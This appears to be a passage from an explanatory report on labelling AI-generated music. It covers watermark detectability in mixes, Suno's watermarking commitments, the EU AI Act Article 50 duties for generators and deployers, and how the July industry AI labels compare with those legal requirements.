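Serra and colleagues drew on published research, a questionnaire and interviews with more than a dozen specialists. They recommended combining cryptographically protected metadata, watermarks and detection, and adding fingerprints where a suitable database exists. The combination makes sense for music because the methods fail for different reasons. Re-exporting a file may remove its metadata but leave the watermark, and a detector can still examine a song from a generator that adds no mark.

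### What marks miss

The choir on "Harbour Lights" would be hard to find even if the AI tool had watermarked it. Suppose the pattern is at 1% of the choir's level, and the choir supplies a tenth of the energy in the finished mix. The pattern is then at about 0.3% of the mix's level, and the score for ten seconds falls from 6.6 to 2.1. The software would need about 100 seconds of choir to get back to 6.6, which is a lot for a part that may only sing in the choruses. A better watermark would improve these numbers, but quiet AI parts are hard to find with watermarks for much the same reason they are hard to find with detectors.

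A watermark that survives the mix still doesn't show which July label applies. A mark from Suno could come from a complete song, a lead vocal or a few bars of strings. Serra and colleagues point out that marks can carry more than a yes or no, so a generator could record whether it made a whole song or only a voice. The mark couldn't show whether the producer later used that voice as the lead or in the background. The distributor would still have to ask the artist, but could ask about a specific vocal instead of relying on the artist to mention it.

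A more serious problem is that some generators don't add marks, and people who want to hide their AI use can choose one of those. By the earlier formula for missing labels, if uploaders declared a fifth of AI tracks, an unlabelled new track on Deezer in April had a 39% chance of being AI. If services also found marks on half of the undeclared AI tracks, the chance for a track with neither a label nor a mark would be 24%. If they found marks on 90% of them, it would be 6%. These discovery rates are invented, but they show that a missing mark would be reassuring only if most undeclared AI tracks carried one.

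### What Suno and other generators have promised

Suno responded to the July announcement the same day. In a statement printed in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’*, it said it was investing in watermarks, fingerprints and other tools that "empower artists to disclose" AI use, but it did not endorse the two labels. Suno had poor relations with the RIAA, which coordinates Universal and Sony's lawsuit against it.

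Suno made a firmer commitment on 6 August. In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, its chief executive, Shulman (2026), wrote that it would adopt new watermarking and fingerprinting technology "in the coming weeks" and work with distribution platforms against fraud and misuse. He described the tools as durable and tamper-resistant. Suno was also starting to introduce transparency tools, in line with emerging industry standards, so that other platforms could identify its songs.

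Shulman did not name a technology or a distributor that would have access to it, and he gave no test results. He also repeated Suno's position that artists and platforms should decide what to disclose, but those two groups may disagree. If an artist chooses not to disclose using Suno, a streaming service that can read Suno's watermark could disclose it anyway. That conflict would be between Suno's paying customers and companies it wants as partners.

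The same post announced an upcoming download policy designed to make it harder to send songs to streaming services in bulk. The policy could do more than any label to limit someone uploading a thousand songs, because it would apply before the songs reach a distributor. Its effect would depend on the limits Suno chose and on how easily people could get round them with several accounts.

It is unclear whether Suno was using its new watermarks and fingerprints by early December. Google had already said in 2023 that it would watermark music from its Lyria model with SynthID, and Udio announced in 2025 that the identification company Audible Magic would fingerprint Udio's songs as they were generated. These measures matter to listeners only if distributors or streaming services use them to check uploads, and it is unclear how many do.

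### What EU law requires of generators

Two duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act matter for music. One applies to providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, and the other to deployers, the people and companies that use those systems professionally.

Providers must mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form and make the mark detectable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a song as an example of synthetic content and include instrumental music. Mixing AI and human material doesn't remove the duty. An American company such as Suno has to comply if it offers its generator in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law definitively, but they are the best indication of how regulators will read it.

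The duty doesn't apply to standard editing or to changes that leave the original substantially the same. The European Commission's examples include noise reduction and equalisation, which the July labels probably don't cover either. But a tool that replaces a singer's voice with a particular star's would almost certainly have to mark the result, since the guidelines require a mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice.

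The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as this is technically feasible. To be robust, they must survive common alterations and deliberate attacks. But the European Commission doesn't expect a provider to use technology that isn't yet available. A generator could therefore comply with the law and still produce songs that lose their watermarks in some edits. This is likely, because Serra and colleagues concluded that every method has weaknesses.

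A provider must also let people who encounter its content check for the mark. In its August post, Suno promised to cooperate with distribution platforms but didn't mention a tool for listeners, which the guidelines would require. A distributor would prefer one tool that reads every generator's marks. The guidelines call for shared standards for this but let companies use their own compatible tools until the standards exist.

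The marks are meant to show how someone made the content, and under the guidelines the marking system shouldn't process information about the creator. A watermark could therefore show a distributor that a thousand tracks came from Suno, but it shouldn't reveal that they all came from the same customer. If Suno wanted to help identify a fraudster, it would need another lawful way to share account information.

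Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies). Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities. IFPI could therefore report a generator that doesn't mark its songs, but it has no comparable way to make Spotify display a July label.

The marking duty in Article 50 covers complete open-source systems, but not developers who publish only a model, although the European Commission encourages them to mark output anyway. Someone with the technical skill to run such a model at home could produce unmarked songs, and could probably switch off the marking in an open-source system too.

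### The December deadline

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. Music Business Worldwide counted Suno among the services that could use this extra time.

Suno may have had less time for its newest models, v6, which came out in September, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). Suno had to mark v6 songs from the day the models launched if regulators treat v6 as a new AI system, but the December date applied if they treat it as an update to an existing service. The guidelines don't directly address a company that puts a new model into its own existing product.

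The deadline passed three days before this account ends, and it is unclear which music generators met it. Listeners should soon be able to check without waiting for a regulator, because the law requires providers to offer a way to detect their marks. If Suno offers no way to check a new song for its mark, that alone would suggest a breach.

Even full compliance from 2 December would leave many AI tracks unmarked. The duty doesn't apply to anything generated before 2 August, which includes the roughly 25 million AI tracks that Deezer probably received in the 18 months before the labels launched. At the rates Deezer reported in April and October, about 10 million more would have arrived during the four extra months. Many of those presumably have no mark, and someone with a stock of old Suno songs can keep uploading them for years.

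### When an artist has to disclose AI use

Deployers have a narrower duty. They have to disclose only "deep fakes", not every use of AI in a song. In audio, a deep fake is AI-made or AI-altered sound that resembles an existing person, thing or event and could mislead someone into believing it is genuine.

A song that clones a real star's voice is clearly a deep fake if listeners could believe the star sang it. The European Commission goes further and counts AI music that resembles the individual style of existing artists as an example of an artistic deep fake. It also reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so Velvet Sundown's invented singer might count even though the voice belonged to nobody.

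Under the guidelines, a fully AI-generated actor is likely to make a film a deep fake, but a computer-made background is not. An AI singer resembles the actor more than the background, though a company could reply to this analogy that pop listeners already expect artificial voices. The case for calling an electronic instrumental a deep fake is weaker, because few people assume that somebody performed every sound. "Harbour Lights" is uncertain too. Its choir sounds like real people, but listeners may not care whether a backing part is authentic, and the guidelines allow for AI changes too minor to affect how people judge the whole.

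The law is less strict about evidently artistic works, including music. Deployers must still disclose a deep fake, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, so they don't have to interrupt a song with a spoken warning. The disclosure must be clear and reach people no later than when they first encounter the content. Information "hidden under layers of menu options" doesn't meet the guidelines, so a credit that listeners have to open, like Spotify's, may not be enough by itself.

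The duty applies only to professional use, which the European Commission defines broadly. The definition includes a hobbyist who regularly earns money from AI songs, but not someone who makes a deep fake song for friends. Artists outside the EU also have this duty if they authorise distribution there, as most people who release music worldwide do.

Whether a record company has a legal duty depends on who controls the AI. If its staff use a voice generator on its instructions, the company is the deployer. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement but takes no part in deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, if a record company leaves all such decisions to an outside producer, the duty may fall on the producer instead. Unfortunately, this gives record companies a legal reason to stay out of decisions they need to know about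 to label a track correctly.

### Must a distributor or streaming service show a label?

Article 50 doesn't require distributors or streaming services to label other people's songs. The European Commission states that companies that only pass on content aren't deployers, though it "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels and help people recognise AI content. Under Article 50, Spotify can therefore receive a watermarked Suno song and show listeners no AI label.

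Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms, including YouTube, to assess and reduce risks to society. The law lists prominent marks on deep fakes as one option for reducing such risks, so it doesn't require a label on every AI song.

A streaming service that offers its own generator also becomes a provider. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said in the staff note that Axios obtained that he expected partners including Spotify to launch AI services that let fans remix music. Spotify would then have to ensure that the remixes carried machine-readable marks, but it would still have no general duty under Article 50 to show listeners a label on songs from Suno.

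The law could still make labels more common by making AI use easier to check. Apple already requires distributors to tag any material use of AI, and Music Business Worldwide noted that marks from generators would give distributors a technical way to detect it. A distributor that ignored a readable Suno mark would also find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known the track used AI. The pressure to label would come from Apple's contracts and the distributors' reputations.

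### Do the July labels help people comply?

IFPI said that the labels support "compliance with evolving requirements across jurisdictions", but it named no law or country. In the EU, this claim is true for some artists and record companies but doesn't apply to generators.

Suno can't meet its marking duty with a July label. The law requires a mark in the generator's output that software can detect, while the July labels are icons for listeners, based on what somebody declares later. An icon beside the title could work well for an artist who has to disclose a deep fake song, since people would see it before they pressed play and it wouldn't affect the music.

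The table compares the two sets of rules. The disclosure column assumes a professional release after 2 August.

| Release | Must the generator mark its output? | Must the artist or record company disclose? | July label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno song with a clone of a star's voice | Yes | Yes, if listeners could believe it | AI-Generated |
| Suno song with a realistic invented singer | Yes | Probably | AI-Generated |
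| Suno electronic instrumental | Yes | Probably not, unless it imitates an artist | AI-Generated |
| "Harbour Lights" | Yes, for the choir | Unclear | AI-Assisted |
| Human recording with AI noise removal | No | No | Probably none |
| Human recording with a realistic AI photo of an invented band on the cover | Yes, for the photo | Probably, for the photo | None |

The labels cover more than the law in some cases, such as the instrumental, but less in the last row, because they exclude cover art. An artist who followed the July definitions exactly could still break EU law with a misleading cover photo. The lowercase "ai" icon may also be too vague to count as a clear disclosure of a deep fake.

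Companies that want more legal certainty can follow a code of practice. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have accepted it as adequate for showing compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission has also proposed its own "AI-generated" icons, as Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The Commission and the Board have not accepted the July labels in this way, so an artist who uses them may have to show a regulator that they were sufficient.

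The artist also has to get the icon in front of listeners. The guidelines suggest using contracts with distribution partners to ensure a label appears, which is realistic for Universal but much less so for a singer who uploads through DistroKid. Until streaming services display the July icons, she could put one on her cover art if her distributor allows it, since the services already show the cover beside the song.
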